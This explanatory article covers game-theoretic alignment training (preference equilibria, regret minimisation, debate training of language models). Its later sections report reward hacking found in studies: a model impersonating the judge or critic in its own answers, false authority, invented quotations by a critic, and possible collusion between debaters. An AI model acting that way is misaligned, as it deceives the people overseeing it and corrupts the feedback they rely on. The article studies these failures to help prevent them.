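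The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the population changes. In a version of Munos and colleagues' example, 35% of people prefer A to B, 35% prefer B to C, and 30% prefer C to A, with each group indifferent about the other pairs. The equilibrium gives A and C 35% of the time each and B 30%. RLHF would always give A, which has the best average record by a small margin, and a slight shift in the population could make RLHF switch entirely to another answer.

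### Self-play and the pull of the starting model

The preference model is most reliable for answers like those it was trained on, so Munos and colleagues give both players a KL penalty relative to the starting model. As in AdvGame, the penalty makes the equilibrium unique, but it also pulls the equilibrium toward the starting model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The equilibrium policy gives A only 73% of the time with a penalty strength of 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time with a strength of 0.01.

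Since both players face the same payoffs, one model can play both sides. Munos and colleagues tested several choices of opponent on a summarising task, with a large language model as the judge. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time, but it lost 85.2% of its comparisons with an RLHF model. Plain self-play was about level with RLHF, winning 48.9% of comparisons. The best policy was trained against a blend of itself and the starting model, weighted mostly towards itself. It won 59.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF model and 59.2% with the plain self-play model, and none of the other models beat it.

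These figures are better evidence about the choice of opponent than about the merits of RLHF. As Munos and colleagues point out, the RLHF model learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, and the reward and preference models may differ in quality. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds signs that plain self-play can be unstable and adds a step to stabilise it, which is a change to the training method rather than the payoff.

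### What the equilibrium inherits from voting theory

Voting theorists have studied the "maximal lottery" since the 1960s. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it is the same as the equilibrium without a KL penalty, and it always gives the Condorcet winner (an answer that beats every other in a majority vote) if there is one.

RLHF does not have this property. In an example by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, with three votes to two against either rival. RLHF in effect adds up each colour's pairwise votes, which gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. When the researchers used RLHF to train a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on simulated comparisons from this population, the model almost always answered red. Without green among the options, it answered blue.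 Self-play on the preferences led to blue in both cases. For the cycle among Ana, Bob and Carla, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green for no good reason.

Duplicating an option also doesn't change its total probability in a maximal lottery. If someone adds a reworded copy of A to the 60% cycle, A and its copy share the one-third probability that A had alone.

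Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how much these properties depend on using the raw probability of winning as the payoff. They found that the exact payoff values matter little. The Condorcet winner is the only equilibrium answer as long as losing a majority vote always gives a lower payoff than a tie, and winning one always gives at least as high a payoff as a tie.

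A stricter condition applies when no single answer beats all the others. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside it. If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle and all three beat D, the Smith set is A, B and C. To keep the equilibrium inside this set, the payoff for y against y′ and the payoff for y′ against y must add up to twice the payoff for a tie. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models used in practice do not guarantee this equality, because their predictions can depend on which answer comes first.

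Suppose, for example, that the model gives the first answer a 55% chance of winning when it truly wins 60% of the time, and a 30% chance when it truly wins 40%. The model is nearly right about D, predicting that it wins 46% of the time against each of the others when the true figure is 49%. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, each of those three then appears to win (50 + 55 + 30)/3 = 45% of the time, and D 46%. The first player's equilibrium strategy is therefore always to answer D, although a majority prefers each of the others to D. A designer can detect the fault by showing the model each pair in both orders and checking whether the two predictions add to 100%, and can repair it by averaging the prediction for one order with 100% minus the prediction for the other.

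The equilibrium does not represent minorities in proportion to their size. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, it always gives A. Some designers would prefer a model that gave A 51% of the time, which is called preference matching. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even if simple scores describe the preferences perfectly.

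Ties leave a smaller gap. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that an answer that no other answer beats is an equilibrium strategy by itself. If two such answers tie, any mixture of them is also an equilibrium, which makes exploitable search possible.

### Trusting the reward or trusting the comparisons

When the payoff is regret across environments, the designer does not have to foresee every situation, but the score must still be correct in the unforeseen ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there.

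The adversary makes errors in the score worse by seeking them out. Suppose a bug in one maze gives 10 points for standing in a certain spot, while reaching the cheese gives 1. A mouse that goes for the cheese has a regret of 9 there, more than in any other maze, so the adversary keeps choosing that maze until the mouse learns to exploit the bug. Inspecting the highest-regret levels by hand during training is therefore worthwhile, since each contains either a weakness in the policy or an error in the score.

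Preference games don't need a score, but they do need accurate comparisons. If the judge picks the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time, whatever else they contain, then the most flattering answer is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always gives it. Munos and colleagues suggest that training on preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, but a policy that learned to flatter this judge would be doing the same thing to a preference model instead of a reward model. To check for this, a designer can have more careful judges compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. If the training judge prefers the trained policy's answers and the careful judges prefer the starting model's, the policy has learned the training judge's mistakes.

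The preference game also gives neither player control over the prompts, so a policy can be close to equilibrium on average and still lose nearly every comparison on one prompt in a thousand, just as the mouse could ignore the cheese in one maze in a thousand.

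## Training two learners so that they approach the equilibrium

Even if a payoff's equilibrium is the behaviour the designer wants, the payoff is no use if training never gets near that equilibrium. Neural networks usually learn by gradient steps, which are small changes to the weights in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Two learners that take such steps against each other tend to cycle, as the hider and the checker did with pure strategies.

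### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 point if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent gets the reverse. At equilibrium both show heads half the time, and the value is 0. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This rises with p at a rate of 4(q − ½), so with a step size of 1/8 the updates are:

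**new p = p + ½(q − ½)**

**new q = q − ½(p − ½)**

Suppose the matcher starts at 60% heads and the opponent at 50%. They can update at the same time, or the matcher can update first and the opponent can then respond to the matcher's new p. The table gives both players' percentages of heads and their joint distance from equilibrium in percentage points.

| Updates | Simultaneous (matcher, opponent) | Distance | Taking turns (matcher, opponent) | Distance |
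|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0, 50.0 | 10.0 | 60.0, 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 57.5, 40.0 | 12.5 | 57.5, 41.3 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 45.6, 35.0 | 15.6 | 48.0, 40.7 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 31.7, 43.1 | 19.5 | 40.3, 48.9 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 29.4, 63.1 | 24.4 | 41.8, 58.1 | 11.5 |

Players who update simultaneously spiral outwards. Each joint step is at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium, so by Pythagoras's theorem it leaves them further away, here by about 12%. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. With steps a tenth as large, the players still end each full circle about 17% further from the equilibrium than they started.

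Players who take turns updating their strategies stay on a closed loop. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves this for zero-sum games without limits on the strategies, as long as the steps are not too large. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) reports the same contrast between divergence and a cycle.

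The score between the two players greatly understates how exploitable they are. After eight simultaneous updates, the matcher loses about 0.11 points a game to its current opponent but would lose 0.41 to a best response. The players' average strategies are much closer to equilibrium than their current ones. When the players take turns updating, the matcher averages 49.6% heads over the first twelve updates and the opponent 50.1%, although both are still circling the equilibrium.

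### Why average play approaches the equilibrium

The two learners' average strategies approach the equilibrium whenever both learners have low hindsight regret. Let w be the first player's average payoff over a long run, r₁ and r₂ the two players' average regrets per round, and x̄ and ȳ their average strategies.

By the same reasoning as for coordinated play, a best response to ȳ earns the first player w + r₁, and a best response to x̄ holds the first player to w − r₂. The gap between these two payoffs is r₁ + r₂, which is also the sum of the exploitabilities of x̄ and ȳ. This argument holds however the learners choose their strategies, so they can use different algorithms. *Parameter-free Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) calls a version of this result the "Folk Theorem", though it is unrelated to the folk theorems about repeated games. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019)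 also gives an example in which the strategies themselves never approach the equilibrium.

### How many rounds it takes

Multiplicative weights is a standard algorithm with low regret. It gives each strategy a weight and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by e^(ηg), where g is what that strategy would have earned in that round and η is a step size.

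If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are n strategies, the best choice of η keeps the average regret after T rounds to at most √(ln n / 2T). For two such learners, the gap is at most twice that:

**gap ≤ √(2 ln n / T)**

The bound therefore gives a gap of at most 0.01 after 20,000 × ln n rounds, with η at 0.02. That is about 138,000 rounds for a thousand strategies. If each strategy is a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln n is about 1,082 and the number of rounds is about 22 million.

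The number of rounds grows much faster as the target gap shrinks. In the prover–estimator example, play had to be within 0.01/256 of equilibrium. With payoffs between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a gap that small takes 65,536 times as many rounds as guaranteeing a gap of 0.01, or about nine billion rounds for a thousand strategies.

The algorithm is impractical for a language model, even if twenty-two million rounds are feasible, because it needs the payoff of every strategy in every round, including those it did not play, and there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ such texts. If a learner receives only the payoff of the text it wrote, the number of rounds it needs generally grows in proportion to n instead of ln n.

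### Games too large to list

In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) put the number of strategies in a debate at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or more, and admitted that none of the algorithms in Hazan's own book on the subject would work at that size. The paper behind the talk, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), looks for a method that would. It models an AI system as an "oracle" that takes the opponent's past strategies and returns the best response to them.

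An exact oracle is not enough to keep a learner's regret low. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows the history can predict the learner's exact best response to it and win every round. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, an efficient algorithm with an exact oracle has regret that grows with the square root of the number of strategies, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ here. A "smooth" oracle makes the learner's choice hard to predict by adding random noise to every strategy's payoff before picking the best. With one call to this oracle per round, a learner can keep its total regret on the order of √(T ln n), much as multiplicative weights does.

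That result is from 2005. The paper's new algorithm also keeps internal regret low, which matters in general-sum games but is not needed for a two-player zero-sum debate. Both results count an oracle call as a single step, however long it takes. A language model may not find its best argument when asked, let alone the best one after noise has changed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ payoffs. Hazan called the algorithm "not yet practical".

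Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to real debates. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, and only the debaters could see the passage. The researchers compared ordinary debates with three noisy versions. The first added noise to the judge's scores before the debaters saw them, the second made the debaters' choice of words more random, and the third did both. The judge picked the right answer most often in the third version (p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence because the researchers tested three versions. They also did not train the models, so the experiment cannot show whether noise brings two learners closer to equilibrium.

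### Averaging weights does not average strategies

By the regret theorem, average play is good, but a developer usually wants to deploy one network. Averaging the weights of past networks does not give a network that plays their average strategy. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). It shows heads 98% of the time whether both weights are 2 or both are −2. Averaging the weights of those two networks gives a network with both weights at 0, which shows heads half the time.

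A developer can play the true average by saving a copy of the policy after every update, drawing one copy at random at the start of each game and using it until the game ends. Drawing again at each move would give a different strategy, because it could combine one copy's opening with another's follow-up. Storing thousands of copies of a large model takes a lot of space, so some methods train a second network to imitate past play instead.

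Averages of recent weights are still useful, probably because networks a few updates apart are similar enough to blend. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found that a moving average of the weights was consistently a stronger policy to deploy than the latest weights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, compared the two in Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, and found that the averaged weights played as well or better and varied less between training runs. Averaging the weights smooths the latest policy, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the result.

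### Keeping a population of past opponents

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker can lose its ability to handle an older attack, which the attacker can then reuse. Population methods prevent this by continuing to train the defender against earlier attackers.

Fictitious play trains each new policy to beat the average of all the earlier ones. Double oracle computes a payoff table for the saved policies and trains the next policy to beat the table's equilibrium mixture. If it starts with rock in rock, paper, scissors, it adds paper and then scissors, and its table then has the same equilibrium as the full game. With exact best responses, both methods eventually reduce exploitability to zero.

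The drawback is that every new policy requires a full training run, and the process may need a great many. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured this in a version of noughts and crosses where players cannot see each other's moves. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. After 512 iterations with exact best responses, fictitious play was still exploitable by 0.29. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies the regret argument at every decision point, was exploitable by 0.0004.

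Researchers are still improving population methods. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports lower exploitability than earlier versions of double oracle, but its tests use small games such as Kuhn and Leduc poker.

### Pulling the players towards a reference

Regularisation pulls each player towards a reference policy, which makes the latest policy converge without storing or averaging old ones. Suppose the players in matching pennies update simultaneously, then move 20% of the way back to an even split after every step. Each step multiplies their distance from equilibrium by 1.118 and the pull then multiplies it by 0.8, so after eight steps the distance has fallen from 10 points to 4.1.

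Here the reference happens to be the equilibrium. In most games nobody knows the equilibrium beforehand, and a fixed reference then introduces a bias, as the starting model does in AdvGame and in Munos and colleagues' preference game. The equilibrium checker inspects part A 25% of the time. If both the checker and the hider pay a KL penalty for departing from an even split, they settle somewhere else:

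| Strength of the penalty | Checker inspects A | Checker's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 28.1% | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 25.3% | 0.003 |

A weaker penalty reduces the bias but also does less to stop the circling. Designers can start with a strong penalty and weaken it during training, or move the reference. Suppose the strength stays at 0.5 and, each time the players settle, their current strategies become the new reference. The checker's rate for A then goes from 41.7% to 27.9%, 22.0%, 22.1%, 24.2% and 25.4%, approaching 25%.

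Magnetic mirror descent is a widely used method of this kind. At each update it looks for the policy that maximises:

**average payoff − α × KL(from the reference) − (1/η) × KL(from the current policy)**

The second penalty keeps each update small. R-NaD, the method behind Google DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, resets the reference periodically. Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* that R-NaD provably converges to an equilibrium, while the guarantee for magnetic mirror descent covers only convergence to the biased equilibrium.

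If a moving reference falls too far behind the policy, a strong penalty can pull the policy back towards outdated play. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared a reference reset every 200 updates with a running average. Both were about 100 updates old on average, but the reset one was 200 updates old just before each reset. Training collapsed into an easily exploited policy in 10 of 40 runs with resets and in none of 40 with the running average. Over the full range of settings, however, there was no significant difference, so more frequent resets would probably have worked too.

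If the pull towards the running average is too strong, learning can instead stall away from the equilibrium. In some larger matrix games, the policy and its running average converged to each other and stopped changing while exploitability was still about 0.1.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, in games with many moves, regularised gradient methods reach an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. This is encouraging for a board game with millions of states, but much less so for a debate, which has a separate state for every exchange the debaters could write.

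### Taking turns and training a leader

Updating the two learners in turn requires no extra computation and makes their average play converge faster. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) proves that, with alternating updates, the gap after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T if some equilibrium uses every strategy. Simultaneous updates appear limited to 1/√T. At these rates, making the gap ten times smaller takes about ten times as many rounds with alternating updates and about a hundred times as many with simultaneous ones. The latest policies may still circle the equilibrium even as the average converges.

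In small games, "optimistic" methods also solve that problem. They anticipate the opponent's next move by assuming that the latest change in the gradient will continue. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) describes one that needs no hand-tuned step size. The method converged at the predicted speed in 240 random matrix games.

In leader–follower training, the learners take turns, but the follower trains until it is close to a best response before each of the leader's updates. The leader therefore in effect improves its own worst case. Suppose the leader in matching pennies wins when the coins match and shows heads 62% of the time. The follower's best response is to always show tails. If each update moves the leader by 5 percentage points, it goes to 57%, 52% and 47%. The follower then switches to heads, which sends the leader back to 52%.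 Smaller steps bring the leader as close to 50% as the designer wants.

The follower never settles at the equilibrium, because it always shows heads or always shows tails, and an opponent can fully exploit either habit. Leader–follower training therefore produces only one usable policy, so the model that the designer wants to deploy, which in an attack game is the defender, should lead. MAGIC trains each side in turn for 15 steps, which is closer to taking turns than to leader–follower training, because 15 steps are too few for either side to find a best response.

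The follower needs many updates for each leader update. Stopping the follower early saves computing power, but training then does not push the leader to fix weaknesses the follower has not found.

### What has worked in large games with hidden information

For years, researchers assumed that plain policy-gradient methods, reinforcement learning methods that developers often use for language models, would fail in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues tested that assumption with 7,000 training runs on five games, each with roughly 6 to 27 million information sets. They calculated exploitability exactly, which earlier studies had done only for much smaller games.

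Three plain methods, PPO, its close relative PPG, and magnetic mirror descent, performed best, and about equally well. R-NaD and a neural version of fictitious play sometimes matched them but usually did worse. PSRO, a neural version of double oracle, mostly failed. In four of the games, half of its settings gave an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, where 1 means that a best-responding opponent always wins.

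Rudolph and colleagues argue that PPO works because, like magnetic mirror descent, it raises the payoff, rewards randomness and keeps updates small. The reward for randomness has to be larger than usual. It worked best at strengths between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01, which may be why earlier researchers found that PPO did badly.

Two of the researchers had helped invent magnetic mirror descent, but the team published every run and its tuning procedure. A more serious limitation is that they tested only one version of each rival method, and four of the five games are similar. The best-performing methods also did not reach equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent ended with an exploitability of about 0.14 in one game and about 0.20 in another. An opponent who fully exploited the 0.14 would do as well as one who won 57% of games and lost the rest.

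Sokota and colleagues used regularised self-play to train Ataraxos, a Stratego program. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, with a bonus for every win. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, which had lost to most of the top players it met at the 2023 world championship.

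Ataraxos's training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both together. When the team weakened the regularisation too slowly, the program did not reach its full strength. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but lost its randomness, learned little afterwards and often became easy to exploit. Stratego is too large for anyone to calculate how exploitable the final program is, and Niemeijer's attempts were a real but short search for a best response.

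Changing where training games start can also help. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) combines this with a moving-average reference and reaches low exploitability in games where useful moves are hard to discover. It also finds that the new starts can bias the equilibrium, and offers a correction. A designer who started debates halfway through existing transcripts would have to watch for the same bias.

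These results make regularised policy gradients the sensible first choice, but in all of these games a program can calculate the payoff exactly with very little compute. A human or model judge is slower, more expensive and sometimes wrong.

### Warning signs during training

The score between the two current players is a poor measure of how close they are to the equilibrium, as the matching pennies example showed. A designer should also save copies of both players at regular intervals and test each new policy against the old ones.

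| What the designer sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates against saved copies rise and fall in turn, or a new policy loses to one that its ancestors beat | The players are circling | Strengthen the pull towards the reference, make updates smaller or add past opponents |
| The attacker uses one attack nearly all the time, or a policy's choices lose their variety | The penalty weakened too fast, or the opponent has stopped adapting | Return to an earlier copy, reward randomness more and check that both sides are still learning |
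| One side wins almost every game | The loser is too weak to learn from its defeats, or the rules favour the winner | Give the loser more updates or easier tasks; if that changes nothing, check the rules (in one of Rudolph and colleagues' games, the first player always wins at equilibrium) |
| Neither policy changes any more | The players are near equilibrium, or too strong a pull has frozen them | Train a fresh opponent against each; if it gains a lot, weaken the penalty or update the reference |

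## What debate training has done to language models

When the judge is fallible, a debater can win more debates either by being right more often or by learning what fools the judge.

Most early experiments did not train the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about stories that the judge could not read. After a debate, model judges picked the right one of two answers 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks. Judges were always more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer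 alone. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters were trained and judges became more accurate, which earlier attempts at training had not achieved. The researchers assigned the debaters their answers, however, so the study could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

### One judge and three ways to train

A Google DeepMind team took up that question in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026). They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward, using competition mathematics problems at about the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy but withheld them from the judge.

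They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was weaker than the model it judged. The team compared three conditions:

1. **Single model.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
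2. **Debate.** Bob, who is the same model with a different prompt, reads Alice's solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads both before deciding.
3. **Verified answers.** A program compares Alice's final answer with the correct one and gives her 1 or 0. This shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

The judge votes eight times on each solution, and each player's payoff is their share of the votes, so the payoffs always add to 1. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. As in Self-RedTeam, a player can also be penalised without the other gaining, here for breaking the required format or exceeding a word limit.

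In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They therefore do not mind if Bob lies, as long as his criticism makes Alice's solutions more accurate.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

When the model trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. In debate, the reward rose less and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

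| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Accuracy after the peak | Reliability of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 72.6% | Falls | Falls steadily |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stays level | Stays level for much longer |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | Stays level | No judge |

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the judge accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

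**(right accepted × wrong rejected − right rejected × wrong accepted) / √(accepted × rejected × right × wrong)**

Suppose Alice solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 60 of her right answers and 10 of her wrong ones. The correlation between the judge's acceptance and the correctness of her answers is 0.52. If she then learns a trick that gets 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones accepted, her average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.95 and the correlation falls to 0.15. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 80% to 71%, so a designer who tracked that share alone would underestimate the damage.

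Debate's peak was 2.1 points above the single model's and 2.6 points below the peak with verified answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. That figure is rough because it comes from three single-model runs, four debate runs and one run with verified answers. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have closed only 23% of the gap.

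Accuracy did not fall afterwards, which is the more useful result. A developer without the correct answers cannot tell when the single model's accuracy peaks, because the reward keeps rising, and may well train the model past that point.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The team trained debate at a quarter of the single model's learning rate, and only about half of each debate batch trained Alice's solutions, so the single model had much more opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Training the single model at the lower rate would show how much of the benefit comes from Bob. But accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, which suggests that training did not simply end before Alice could start hacking the judge.

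### What the models learned to write

The single model's most common trick was to write comments in its solution as if it were the judge or Bob. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The model also wrote with false authority, relied on unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

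In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in numerical order during the day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type it after some of the others, and the right answer is 704. The judge accepted Alice's solution, which included an imaginary Bob who "can't find flaws".

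With a real opponent, Alice did not develop the habit of impersonation, but she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Bob often pointed out steps she had skipped or not justified. In one debate, she assumed that a quantity could take its lowest conceivable value. Bob replied that an equation requiring three positive roots would then have only one real root, and the judge checked this and ruled against her. Bob also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this seldom won him a majority of the votes.

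Rewards influenced the trained debaters' behaviour more than instructions did. One prompt told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way with either prompt, because he received more reward when the judge rejected her solution. Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers and hide her mistakes. She did so at first, but she learned to ignore the instruction during training, and her accuracy reached a similar peak.

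They describe this as a relatively mild test, since a learned aim might persist more strongly than one given in a prompt. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that already misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge. They rely on starting with models that do not collude and training them in a way that gives them no incentive to do so.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. If the judge sides with Bob whatever Alice writes, her reward is about 0 for both right and wrong answers, so she learns nothing about mathematics from it.

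The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, though Bob could still reason privately for longer. Peak accuracy was similar with all three limits. At 150 words, Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players. A word limit is a crude restriction because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. It also leaves Bob with an advantage, since he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution while she has to prepare for any critique he might write.

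Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by another group in which solutions became more accurate even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. That group used an easier set of problems, most of which its model could already solve.

Letting Alice reply to Bob brought no benefit with the ordinary judge, but it helped with a weaker one. To weaken the judge, the DeepMind team stopped it from reasoning and restricted its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then easily swayed it by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could answer him, accuracy came close to what the ordinary judge had achieved without a reply. Her replies were not well argued, however, and included text in capital letters and accusations against Bob.

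### Whether training had settled

To see whether the players were still improving, the team also played saved copies of Alice against saved copies of Bob. They paired each Alice with Bobs saved at the same point in training and up to 5% of the run earlier or later.

Later Alices won more often against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later Bobs did better against the same Alice for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and no clear cycles appeared. This fits with accuracy levelling off at about 40%.

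The test shows that the two players had largely stopped learning from each other, but not that they were near equilibrium. An opponent trained from scratch against the final Alice might still find a weakness that Bob had missed.

### Does the opponent have to learn?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using a fixed critic during training worked no better than using none. They concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice.

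Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found little sign of this in a test that imitates training by selecting among many outputs. For each of 28 questions in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles, the group sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model scored every pair of solution and critique. Choosing the best-scoring of ten solutions stands in for training Alice, and choosing the most damaging of ten critiques for training Bob.

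On the coding questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critique reversed this. But using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference.

The two results may be compatible. Selection works on one question at a time and can find only answers that the model already gives fairly often. Training can also produce a trick that works on nearly every question, such as impersonating the judge. The DeepMind team found that skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. A learning opponent may be most useful against such general tricks, but neither experiment settles this. A fixed critic needs less compute, so a designer should try one for comparison before relying on a second learner.

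The judge must also be able to use a good critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested untrained models on coding problems and visual puzzles. Debate raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and did not help in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at making this distinction and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

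Kenton and colleagues' judge may have fallen short on the second condition. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. So one reason debate did not match verified answers may be that the judge responds too weakly to sound criticism.

### A prover that hardly changed

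Prover–estimator debate, which aims to stop a debater from hiding a flaw in a long argument, was much less successful in a trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models from OpenAI and Google judged the final claims in place of a human.

With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed. The two larger models showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near one half, even though it had the passage, and the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated.

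Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee that gradient training will produce the intended behaviour. That is true in general, but they also describe the failure as structural, not just a result of small scale. Their experiment cannot show this, because a prover that stays close to its starting point has barely responded to the incentives, so its behaviour is weak evidence of where they would lead.

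The training was also very short. It updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a run of 100. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou point out that the models were small, the debates shallow and the final judgements noisy. They also did not test the protocol on deliberately hidden flaws, which it is meant to handle.

The two players also weren't playing the zero-sum game that the theorem describes. The estimator learned to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the larger model's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover was rewarded separately for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. These rewards do not cancel, since both players could gain from subclaims that are easy to judge and lead to the right answer. The theorem therefore would not have predicted the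 outcome even if the players had reached equilibrium.

The trial is more useful as a guide to what must work before the game begins. Guan and Hou recommend first checking that the final judgements are consistent, then training the estimator on a fixed set of subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training both players together. During training, a flat KL divergence indicates that the prover is not learning, regardless of how its reward appears to change.

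### Competition without a reply

Kenton and colleagues also tried a contest with no critic. The judge saw two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and chose the one it rated higher, which received a payoff of 1 while the other received 0. The payoffs added to a constant, yet Alice learned to hack the judge even faster than in ordinary single-model training. The judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness, and there was no critic to point out mistakes in either solution.

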